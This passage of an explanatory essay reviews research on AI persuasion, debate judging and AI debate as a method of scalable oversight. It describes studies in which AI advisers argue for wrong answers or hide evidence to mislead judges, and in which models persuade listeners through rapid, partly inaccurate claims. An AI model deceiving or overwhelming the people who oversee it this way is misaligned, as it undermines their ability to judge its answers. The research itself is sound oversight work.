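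Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was constrained, they rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and they found the AI more humanlike.

The evidence is stronger for length and speed than for the number of claims. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the constrained or unconstrained AI, so they can be fairly confident that the constraint made the AI less persuasive. But they didn't vary the number of claims separately, and a fit across 13 group averages could partly reflect something else that the more talkative groups had in common.

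It's also unclear why more claims would help. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade people a little more, that a longer list may be more likely to include an argument a particular person finds convincing, or that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. These explanations have different implications for a system that tries to predict arguments.

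If making more claims works because each one is another chance to change the listener's mind, a fast system has little need for prediction. Suppose each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of changing a listener's mind. The chance that at least one works is then 46 percent with 12 claims and 85 percent with 37. A human who can make only a few points has to guess which ones will work on this listener, while the AI system can include them all. If people instead treat the number of arguments as a sign of strength, adding claims will help a persuader whether or not they improve the case.

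Project Debater's match doesn't fit neatly with these results. The audience thought Project Debater had taught them more than Natarajan had, yet their opinions moved towards his side. He argued that the money could do more good elsewhere, however much preschool helped. Nobody in the later experiments made that kind of reply to the AI.

### Inaccurate claims and fading effects

The number of accurate claims was less closely related to persuasion than the number of all claims, with an *R*² of 0.75 instead of 0.89. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and also with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

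Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. All these results depend on the automated fact-checking, which will have made some mistakes.

Slonim and colleagues had thought a machine was unlikely to win a debate with a strategy that people couldn't follow. The participants could presumably follow each message, but 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation is about one every 23 seconds. Hardly anyone could check claims at that rate, so a persuader can win even when listeners understand its strategy.

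Most of the persuasion had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers recontacted everyone who had taken part. In the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of all the human persuaders together had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI systems were still ahead by 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

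Even a small lasting effect is some evidence that people changed their minds and weren't just trying to please the researchers. It is much weaker evidence that a single conversation with an AI system will change how someone votes a year later.

### Whether AI systems win in the same way as people

The contests differ in too many ways to show a trend.

| Source | AI system | Human side | Who decided | Result |
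|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slonim and colleagues | Project Debater, 2019 | One champion, live | Audience, by swing vote | Human won |
| *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Non-professionals, live | Five annotators | Human won 44% |
| Belluzzo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 20 experienced debaters, live | Five raters per debate | AI won 51.2% |
| Roush and colleagues | gpt-4.1-mini, 2025 | Pre-written cases | Gemini | AI won 85% |
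| Hackenburg and colleagues | Six models, 2024 to 2026 | 56 elite debaters, live | The person being persuaded | AI ahead by 4.6 points |

AI systems lost or drew when experienced debaters could answer them directly. They won clearly when nobody could answer them, or when the human side was a prepared text and another AI system was the judge. But the systems that faced experienced live opponents were also older, and none of these studies tested a 2026 model in a full debate against a live champion. The studies therefore don't show how much of the difference in results comes from better models and how much from easier contests.

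Packing a speech with claims might be less effective against an opponent. If someone makes 37 claims, an able debater could pick out a false one and use it to cast doubt on the rest. But the opponent might instead run out of time and leave most of the claims unanswered. The effect probably depends on the judge. WUDC's rules give no credit for the number of arguments in itself, whereas DeepDebater's automated judge praised the system for dense evidence.

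Typing also put the debaters at a disadvantage. They sent 54 words every 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, including time to read and think. Hackenburg and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, and the debaters couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A speaker at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute says about 1,000 words in a seven-minute speech, more than three times the length of the AI systems' average message. If the AI systems won mainly by delivering more information, their lead should shrink when debaters speak. Hackenburg and colleagues leave speech for future research, and note that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more in spoken debate.

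The debaters and the AI systems also used different strategies. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. In the experiments on political opinions, the researchers told every AI system to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found that this worked best. The AI systems' strategy therefore doesn't show what they would have done without instructions, much less that they foresaw what a skilled human would do.

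A direct test would give an AI system and several debaters the same motion, side and point in a debate. Researchers would then group the replies by position and count how often the AI system chose the same position as a human. They would compare this rate with how often two humans choose the same position, since even a perfect imitation couldn't be expected to exceed that rate. The conversations Hackenburg and colleagues collected could support part of this test, because thousands of people and AI systems argued about the same ten policies. But the researchers have released only 24 examples, because most of the transcripts contain personal data or could help someone train a more persuasive model.

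Such a test is becoming harder to run because debaters now use AI systems to prepare. One competitor at the World Universities Debating Championships has described taking a *case file*, a set of notes on likely topics, that a chatbot had written. She and her partner chose the topics and questions, and the chatbot supplied the arguments and examples. In a round about a common currency for the Pacific Alliance, a Latin American trade bloc, she read some of the text word for word. She still had to check the file for mistakes beforehand and decide which parts suited the debate, as she would have with notes from a coach.

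Several major tournaments have banned electronic devices during rounds, but debaters can still use arguments they learned or printed beforehand. If two teams have asked similar chatbots about the same topic, they may make the same arguments even if neither team judged them the strongest. An AI system could then predict both teams' arguments fairly well, because some of them would have come from an AI system.

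## How tournament judges and audiences decide who won

Two teams can bring the same arguments to a round and still finish first and last. The result depends on how well each team explains them, what the other teams reply, and what the judge will count. Tournament judges follow written rules on what counts, while audience members can vote for any reason.

### How a trained judge reaches a decision

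WUDC overhauled its manual in 2021, and later tournaments have amended it. DebateUP's *Documentos importantes para tu participación* (2025), the rulebook for a university league held in December 2025, contains a Spanish adaptation of the overhauled manual.

Under these rules, the judge has to set aside much of what she knows and imagine an average informed voter, who regularly reads the front pages and world news of major international outlets but no specialist literature. This voter knows that North Korea tests nuclear weapons but not what the tests achieved, so a speaker can mention the tests in passing but has to argue for any claim about their results. An economist on the panel has to judge as if she didn't understand the term "Laffer curve", because most people wouldn't. The voter also comes from no particular country, so a team has to explain Peruvian politics as it would to a foreigner,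 even if everyone in the room is Peruvian.

The judge also sets aside her opinion of the motion, because otherwise the side judges tended to disagree with would find it harder to win. She ignores her own taste in speeches too, since debaters often come to enjoy styles and jokes that mean nothing to an ordinary voter.

She then works out what the teams disagreed about and what each side needed to prove, which debaters call its *burdens*. If the motion is that a city should make its buses free, the teams might disagree about whether drivers would switch to the bus and whether the city could still afford frequent service. Even an excellent speech on the history of buses wouldn't help a team win, because neither side needs to prove anything about that history.

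For each disputed point, the judge asks what the speakers proved. They can offer evidence, explain how one thing causes another, appeal to a widely shared moral intuition, show that the opposite view has an unacceptable consequence, or give listeners an emotional reason to care. DebateUP ranks none of these above the others. Precision and detail make a reason stronger. The judge accepts what speakers tell her unless it plainly contradicts common knowledge or is extremely improbable. She doesn't score style separately, so speakers get no credit for a powerful sentence that contains no reason or for a good reason that nobody could follow.

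Finally, the judge considers how much each proven point matters and compares the teams. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), the equivalent tournament for school teams, uses a similar standard. In training material for its 2023 tournament, WSDC asks judges to compare the teams' whole performances rather than decide mainly on whether each team fulfilled its role.

In a British Parliamentary debate, the judge compares six pairs of teams, including the two pairs that share a side. How teams deal with each other affects these comparisons. Opponents may interrupt a speech with a point of up to 15 seconds, and each speaker should accept at least one. Under the 2015 WUDC rules, judges may suspect a speaker of avoiding an opposing team if he keeps refusing its points and then accepts the first one from the other opposing team.

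The judge must also ignore anything a speaker says after seven minutes and 15 seconds, and any new argument in the last speech on either side, even if it persuaded her. Without the second rule, the final opposition speaker could win with an argument that nobody had a chance to answer.

The team in first place gets three points, and the others get two, one and zero. This ranking may not show which side of the motion was more persuasive. If one team supporting the motion comes first and the other comes last, each side has a total of three points.

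### When judges on a panel disagree

Panels at these tournaments usually discuss the debate, look for a ranking that everyone can accept and vote on whatever they still disagree about. But voting doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three judges all put team D last and rank the other teams as follows:

- Judge 1: A, B, C
- Judge 2: B, C, A
- Judge 3: C, A, B

Three judges can split so that two put team A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. No ranking fits all three majorities, so someone has to change their mind or have a deciding vote. The announced result may not show how close the decision was.

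What agreement on a panel means also depends on whether the judges vote before or after discussing the debate. WSDC judges used to submit their ballots before any discussion. In 2022, WSDC introduced *conferral*, in which each judge makes an initial decision from her notes, discusses the debate with the other judges, and then submits a ballot, which may differ from her initial decision.

Suppose one team argued better, and each of three judges has an independent 70 percent chance of picking that team. If they vote separately, the panel will be unanimous 37 percent of the time and the majority will be right 78 percent of the time. If they confer and the outvoted judge always gives way, every panel will be unanimous but still right only 78 percent of the time.

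Discussion can also correct mistakes, for instance when one judge missed a reply that another wrote down. Researchers can't tell from the final ballots whether a judge learned something or just gave in. To measure how reliably judges agree, they would need the judges' decisions from before the discussion, and would have to allow for chance, since two judges who each tossed a coin to choose between two teams would agree half the time.

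### The same round under different rules

In American policy debate, judges have more freedom to set their own standards. Many publish a *paradigm*, a statement of how they decide debates, which teams can read beforehand. One judge might vote for a plan if it would do more good than harm. Another might try to set aside her own views and let the debaters argue about which standard to use. Many judges also treat a *dropped* argument, one the other team never answered, as conceded.

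*Adjudicating a CARD Debate*, a judging guide for a different format in which all quoted evidence comes from one shared library, also emphasizes replies. Judges who follow it identify the main disagreements, decide which arguments remain undefeated after the responses, and use the debaters' own reasons why some arguments matter more. An answer in cross-examination counts only if a debater repeats it in a speech.

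How judges treat dropped arguments can decide a round. Suppose two teams debate free buses. The team for the motion explains how free travel would reduce traffic, and adds in one sentence that it would cut crime by giving teenagers a way home. The team against replies that most new passengers would otherwise have walked, and that without fare income the city would have to run fewer buses. It doesn't mention crime. The team for the motion disputes the point about fewer buses, then ends by pointing out that the other team hasn't answered its argument about crime.

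Invented numbers make the difference easier to see, though judges don't add up numbers like this. Each argument would have a certain importance if it were true, and the judge gives it some share of that importance.

| Argument | Importance | Informed voter gives | Judge who counts dropped arguments as conceded gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less traffic (for) | 6 | 50%, or 3 | 50%, or 3 |
| Less crime (for) | 4 | 10%, or 0.4 | 100%, or 4 |
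| Fewer buses (against) | 10 | 50%, or 5 | 50%, or 5 |
| Result | | Against wins, 5 to 3.4 | For wins, 7 to 5 |

The two judges agree about both arguments the teams debated. The verdict changes if a judge gives the crime argument more than half its importance.

The two approaches can lead to the same decision. An informed voter is supposed to accept an unanswered claim if it's reasonably plausible, so a minute's explanation of how stranded teenagers get into trouble could have won the round with either judge. A policy judge whose paradigm requires a reason for every claim, even a dropped one, might also have voted against the motion.

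A judge who treats dropped arguments as conceded encourages teams to make many short arguments, because the opponent has to spend time on each one. Fast AI systems would have a large advantage before such a judge. Reading the judge's paradigm should therefore help in predicting which arguments a team will choose.

### What predicts a speaker's score

Tournament judges also score individual speakers. Nguyen, Vente and colleagues, in *Acoustic-Prosodic, Lexical and Demographic Cues to Persuasiveness in Competitive Debate Speeches* (2021), tested how well a program could predict these scores without assessing the arguments. They collected 674 speeches from YouTube videos of world championships, European championships and an invitational tournament between 2008 and 2018. Men gave 475 of them and women gave 199.

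The researchers measured each speaker's loudness, pitch and voice quality, as well as features of the words, such as their length and the number of fillers like "um". They also recorded the gender of the speakers and judges, whether the speaker was a native English speaker, and whether the speaker's university was in the world's top 50. They trained the program on nine-tenths of the speeches and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every speech had been used for testing.

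| Information | Share of variation in scores explained (*R*²) |
|---|---|
| Voice | 0.18 |
| Demographics | 0.24 |
| Words | 0.31 |
| Words and demographics | 0.40 |

The best result, an *R*² of 0.40, still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Guessing the average score for every speaker would typically be off by about 4.1 points, and an *R*² of 0.40 reduces that error to about 3.2 points. Prediction may be harder here because most of the videos come from the top rounds of tournaments, so the speakers were all fairly good. They averaged 78.4, compared with 75 for debaters in general.

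Speakers who used longer words and more nouns tended to score higher, while those who used more fillers tended to score lower. Speeches with more text also scored higher. The average speech had 1,522 words, or more than 200 a minute. In the analysis of words alone, an extra 950 characters, a typical difference between speeches, was associated with about 1.4 more points. Judges aren't supposed to reward quantity in itself, but a fast speaker has time to explain more, and experienced debaters may be both faster and better.

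Some results depend on which other factors the analysis includes. Hedges such as "sort of" were associated with lower scores when the analysis included only words, but with slightly higher scores when it also included demographics. Speaking for a top-50 university was associated with a slightly lower score in the analysis of demographics alone, but with a score about one point higher in the combined analysis. Neither result is a sound basis for advising debaters.

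The judges' gender was another strong predictor, but Nguyen and colleagues used two overlapping measures of it, and one predicted higher scores while the other predicted lower ones. If the measures mean what their names suggest, together they imply that a speaker scored about 1.9 points more when a three-judge panel had two women instead of one. Women may have scored more generously, but the difference could also have arisen if, for example, later tournaments had both more women judging and higher scores in general.

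The comparison between male and female speakers is unreliable. In the paper's table, women have the higher average score, 78.63 against 77.84, but the overall average of 78.40 is only possible if those two figures are swapped. The *R*² for women in the combined analysis is 0.24 in the text and 0.0024 in the table. If the text is right, the program predicted women's scores moderately well, but if the table is right, it hardly predicted them at all.

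### How a swing vote can favour the less popular side

Audiences have no judging manual, but the method of counting their votes can also affect who wins. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a motion before the debate, 20 oppose it and 20 are undecided. The two sides then argue equally well, meaning each wins over 20 percent of the people who didn't already agree with that side.

| | For | Against | Undecided |
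|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| After | 56 | 32 | 12 |
| Change | −4 | +12 | −8 |

The side against the motion wins over 12 of the motion's supporters and 4 undecided people. The side for the motion wins over only 4 opponents and 4 undecided people, because there were fewer opponents to convert. The side against therefore wins the swing vote by 16 points. To tie, the side for the motion would have to win over about 47 percent of the people who didn't support the motion at the start, more than twice the other side's rate.

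This advantage depends on committed people changing sides. If only undecided people change their vote, and both sides win over the same number, the result is a tie whichever side was more popular at the start. The advantage is probably smaller in real debates than in this example, since people who have made up their minds should be harder to persuade. Still, it could have helped Natarajan against Project Debater.

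The audience can also cheat. If five supporters of the motion claim to be undecided in the first vote, their side will gain five points when they vote honestly in the second.

### Strong arguments or good style

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the debate about millennials, used the swing vote to look for habits that winning teams share. They identified each side's talking points from the words it favoured in its opening speeches, then tracked who used them during the open discussion. Winners tended to take up their opponents' points instead of promoting their own, as the winning team in the millennials debate did when it answered the argument about volunteering.

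Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, in *Winning on the Merits* (2017), added 11 debates from the same series, for a total of 118. The side supporting the motion won 60 of them, so always predicting a win for that side would have been right 51 percent of the time. The results show no sign that either side had an advantage, but a sample of this size is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 42 to 60 percent.

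The researchers wanted to separate the strength of a side's material from its speaking style. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for instance, the execution of innocent people is a topic that helps abolitionists however they phrase it. One speaker claimed that 4.1 percent of people convicted in capital cases were innocent and asked whether the audience would accept that error rate in flying.

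A program divided each debate into topics, 13.7 on average, and labeled each topic strong or weak for each side. It inferred these labels, since no one had marked which topics were strong. The version that worked best began by labeling a topic strong for a side if that side talked about it more than its opponents did. The program then learned which features of language were associated with winning when speakers used strong or weak topics, revised its labels to fit, and repeated the process. For a debate it hadn't seen, it chose the labels that gave each side its highest score, then predicted that the side with the higher score had won.

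| Information | Winners predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 58.5% |
| Single words and pairs of words | 63.6% |
| All measured features of language and interaction | 66.1% |
| The same features, with inferred strength | 73.7% |

On the debates that Zhang and colleagues used, the full program was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for their method.

Adding strength raised the number of correct predictions from 78 to 87. The researchers also tried eight versions of the program, with different starting guesses and rules about the labels. Their accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 73.7 percent and averaged 71 percent, so the highest figure may slightly overstate the program's accuracy.

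The program also labelled 59.5 percent of topics as strong for winners, against 54.5 percent for losers. But for this comparison Wang and colleagues had trained it on all the debates and their results. Because it chose labels that helped account for who won, the higher figure for winners is not surprising.

Ratings by people are better evidence. Three annotators read the arguments on each topic in 20 of the debates without seeing the results. Among the topics that made sense to them, they rated 44.4 percent as strong for the winners and 30.1 percent as strong for the losers. All three found more strong topics on the winning side. But they often disagreed about individual topics. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also read the debaters' own words, so good style could have made a topic seem stronger.

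Even if winners do have stronger material, it may not be logically stronger. The researchers' example of a strong topic for death penalty supporters is the gory details of a murder, which might move an audience without showing that execution is better than life in prison. The finding therefore offers little support for the idea that skilled debaters converge on the logically strongest positions.

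The program also judged 31 percent of topics to be strong for both sides. In a debate on admitting 100,000 Syrian refugees to the United States, one side argued that eight in ten refugees resettled by an aid organisation had found work within six months. The other replied that resettling a family in America costs about 13 times as much as resettling it closer to home. Both sides were talking about resettlement, so a debater who knew only that the topic was strong wouldn't know which aspect to emphasise.

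When winners changed topic, they moved to one that was strong for them 61.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.6 percent for losers. The researchers suggest that winners strategically change the subject to their strong topics. But 59.5 percent of the winners' topics were strong anyway, so choosing at random would have worked almost as well. Losers would have done slightly better at random. The difference could therefore come almost entirely from winners having a larger share of strong topics, rather than from skill in choosing between them.

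### Why a correct prediction may explain little

A program can predict winners from things that didn't cause them to win. In the debates that Wang and colleagues studied, speakers said "we" more often on strong topics and "you" more often on weak ones. This helps the program estimate how strong a topic is, but replacing every "you" with "we" wouldn't give a speaker better material. Applause may also be a sign that the audience already agrees.

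Taking up an opponent's points could work in the same way. Doing so may itself persuade people, or teams may do it when they have a good reply, and the reply persuades them. Counting shared words can't distinguish between these explanations, or even between a good reply and a bad one. To test them, a researcher would have to vary how much a speech engages with the opponent while keeping the quality of its arguments the same.

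Studying an audience as a whole also hides differences between voters. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) therefore looked at individual votes on debate.org, where people debated in writing and could list their religion and politics on their profiles. They found that voters' religious and political beliefs mattered more than the debaters' language in predicting whom a voter would find more convincing. Researchers who leave out voters' beliefs could attribute a win to the debater's style when it came from voters who already leaned toward the winner.

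Tournament judges imagine an informed voter who has no religion or party. If they succeed, their verdicts should depend less on who is judging than votes on debate.org depended on who was voting. The results for the gender of judging panels leave some doubt about how well judges do this, but don't settle the question.

### Language models as judges

A language model that judges debates can be biased even though it belongs to no political party. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), Liu, Liu and He found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at picking the winners of debates than people or earlier programs. Both models also tended to favour whichever side spoke last, which might also help explain why the models in *The Thin Line* favoured the second player.

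In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues compared language models with human judges on more than 600 debate speeches. The larger models came close to individual human judgments in some respects, but their overall pattern of judging differed substantially from people's. The study used individual speeches rather than full debates, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can follow a dispute from one speech to the next and notice which arguments nobody answered.

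Agreement with human judges is a reasonable test of a model if researchers compare it with how often the humans agree among themselves. If two trained judges choose the same winner 70 percent of the time and the model agrees with each of them 70 percent of the time, it agrees with them as often as another person would. But copies of one model may share more mistakes than separate human judges do. In the earlier example, three human judges who were each right 70 percent of the time formed a panel that was right 78 percent of the time, because they made their mistakes independently. Three copies of a model that all favour the last speaker would make the same mistakes, so a panel of them would be no more accurate than one copy.

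## Whether judges of AI debates pick the correct answer

Researchers who test debate as a method of oversight use questions with known answers, as in the experiment with science-fiction stories, so they can check whether the judge was right. A tournament ballot doesn't show this, because nobody can look up the answer to a question like whether a city should make its buses free. In the tests, one debater defends the right answer and another defends a wrong one, and the researchers count how often the judge, who knows less than the debaters, picks the right one. They compare this with the judge's accuracy without any help and after consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser.

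A judge who guesses between two answers will be right half the time. If judges who know nothing about the question do much better than that after hearing two equally skilled debaters, the correct answer must have been easier to argue for, at least with those judges and that kind of question.

### The first experiments used long texts

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. Most people get its hardest questions wrong after 45 seconds with the text, but careful readers with unlimited time all choose the same answer.

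In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who hadn't read the whole text, saw both arguments and chose an answer, but the arguments didn't help them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. People still did about as well without arguments as with them, and the researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for these questions.

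A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result with the experiment in which debaters showed the judge short quotations from a story. Of their 19 participants, 12 were on New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

The judges' mistakes suggested that better debaters would widen this gap. In 46 percent of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33 percent, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing their mind. In consultancy, however, 52 percent of the mistakes happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence from the judge, and a more skilled adviser would presumably hide it better.

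When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate and consultancy worked equally well. Michael and colleagues thought this might be because GPT-4 couldn't yet argue or deceive as well as a person, or because they hadn't found the best instructions for it.

### More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tried harder to get good arguments out of language models. In their main experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive one. Neither step used information about which answer was right. Debates had three rounds and at most 900 words, the same limit as consultancy.

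| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Readers with access to the text score about 89 percent on QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues expected readers to score higher on the questions they selected, but a judge who saw only a debate still came close.

The researchers also ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters and gave each version two chess-style ratings, one for debates in which it defended the right answer and one for debates in which it defended a wrong one. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to win about 64 percent of the time. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Judges therefore reached more accurate verdicts when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against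 each other.

In consultancy, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. This follows partly from the design, because advisers defend the wrong answer half the time, so one who always succeeded would leave the judge right half the time. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so their gains partly cancel out and the evidence in the story can still favour the honest side.

### Why a hidden text matters so much

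Suppose a judge must decide why a captain turned his ship around. One debater says the captain feared a mutiny, and the other says he was low on fuel. The second debater quotes the sentence in which the captain checks the fuel gauge, and the software confirms that the quotation is real, so the judge learns an important fact without having to trust anyone. The first debater can quote other passages but can't invent a scene in which the crew threatens the captain.

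The judge in this example could have answered the question unaided by reading the story. The debaters save the judge time by pointing out the relevant passages. But when overseeing very capable AI systems, a judge will often be able to see everything and still not work out the answer. An honest debater can't reveal a mistake in a long proof by quoting the proof, so they have to describe the mistake in a way the judge can recognise.

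A judge who can see the whole problem may also do fairly well alone, so a debate can help less. When the story is hidden, the judge usually starts with little idea which answer is correct. In 91 percent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a 45 to 55 percent chance of being correct.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended these experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser had to defend a randomly chosen answer. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, judges weren't consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Debate could lower their accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was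 the same model.

These two results are compatible. An adviser who has to argue for a wrong answer half the time can make a judge less accurate than the judge would be with no adviser. Adding an opponent can reverse much of that loss in accuracy without making the judge more accurate than before the conversation.

### Judges who already have beliefs about the question

People who judge claims about medicine often have a reason to prefer one answer, unlike people who judge debates about a science-fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, using sources that the researchers had supplied. The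 judge could question both copies over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points, both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that people with mainstream views did 15.2 points better after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that difference arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Sceptics did 4.7 points better after debate than after consultancy, which could easily be due to chance. They also started out almost as accurate as the others, so their general views can't have misled them about many of these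 particular claims.

In the consultancy sessions, where each judge heard from a single AI adviser, judges who were wrong at first ended up right 75 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth. Judges who were right at first ended up wrong 51 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the falsehood. So advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, even without an opponent.

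Judges were less likely to give up a correct answer when an opponent was present. Depending on how confident they had been, 12 to 20 percent of judges who started with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 27 to 41 percent after consultancy, which has no opponent.

Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence in an answer and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so the consultancy group would have scored better by always saying 50 percent.

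In conversations described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when the listener had little confidence. They were less successful with false claims when the listener was already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21 percent of their initial answers with at least 90 percent confidence, and 45 percent of those were wrong, so only about one initial answer in nine was both that confident and correct.

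### Correcting mistaken beliefs about technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that people would get wrong because of mistaken general beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to accept that in the 1970s the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight, when in fact it banned such flights.

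Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, with up to 100 words a turn. They had no hidden text to quote from, though they presumably knew much more about the subjects than the judges did. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

The five experiments had 507 participants. The main result comes from 92 of them, who chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. The number of correct answers rose from 38 (41.3 percent) to 53 (57.6 percent), as 19 people switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it. Among 80 people who talked to a single adviser instead, the number of correct answers fell from 41 to 39. The adviser corrected 16 people and misled 18, yet the group's average confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 in the debate group.

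This is good evidence that debates corrected more mistakes than they caused, but weaker evidence that they made people reliable judges. With 92 people, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6 percent has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The group also started below 50 percent, which gave it more room to improve than the consultancy group had. The two groups' final accuracy differed by nine points, which could happen by chance in groups of this size.

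People with a mistaken general belief improved the most, from 20 to 44 percent correct, but most of their answers were still wrong. In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered another question about the same technology, and they were right 58.4 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but 58.4 percent isn't clearly better than guessing.

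### Combining several judges

Carro and colleagues got the highest accuracy from human judges by combining their votes. After the experiments, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1 percent) before the debates and in 45 (62.5 percent) afterwards. When more confident votes counted for more, the combined vote was right in 33 groups (45.8 percent) before and 47 (65.3 percent) afterwards.

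Weighting therefore added only two correct groups to the final total. Voting itself contributed more, since the 216 people had a net gain of 13 percentage points as individuals, while the groups gained 19. The researchers formed these groups afterwards, so the members couldn't influence each other.

In another experiment, discussion didn't improve judges' accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0 percent to 62.2 percent. Seven people abandoned the right answer and six abandoned the wrong one. Having people discuss the debate with two language models didn't clearly help either.

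When language models judged the debates, the results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most of the commercial models could already answer many of the questions, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

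The researchers also instructed language models to hold a mistaken general belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in this role fell from 13 to 8 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 percent. But the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to revise that viewpoint if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled this conflict.

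In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges, about half of whom held mistaken beliefs, a correct minority was more likely to abandon its answer than an incorrect one. In three-judge panels, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a lone judge with the wrong answer. Panels that had to reach agreement did even worse, with accuracy falling from 49 to 44 percent during the discussion.

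Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, members of a correct minority gave way 11 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for members of an incorrect minority. This offers some support for theorists who recommend varied juries, but the judges on the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so either the models or the personalities could have made the difference.

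### When the judge can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong language model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. A critic read the answer and chose whether to agree, so neither had to defend an answer it considered wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

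The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from better recognition of wrong answers.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. The judges also checked the critic's claims. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can trace what the program would do with one. A judge who notes only that the two debaters disagree learns very little. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 67 percent of correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31 percent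 with one.

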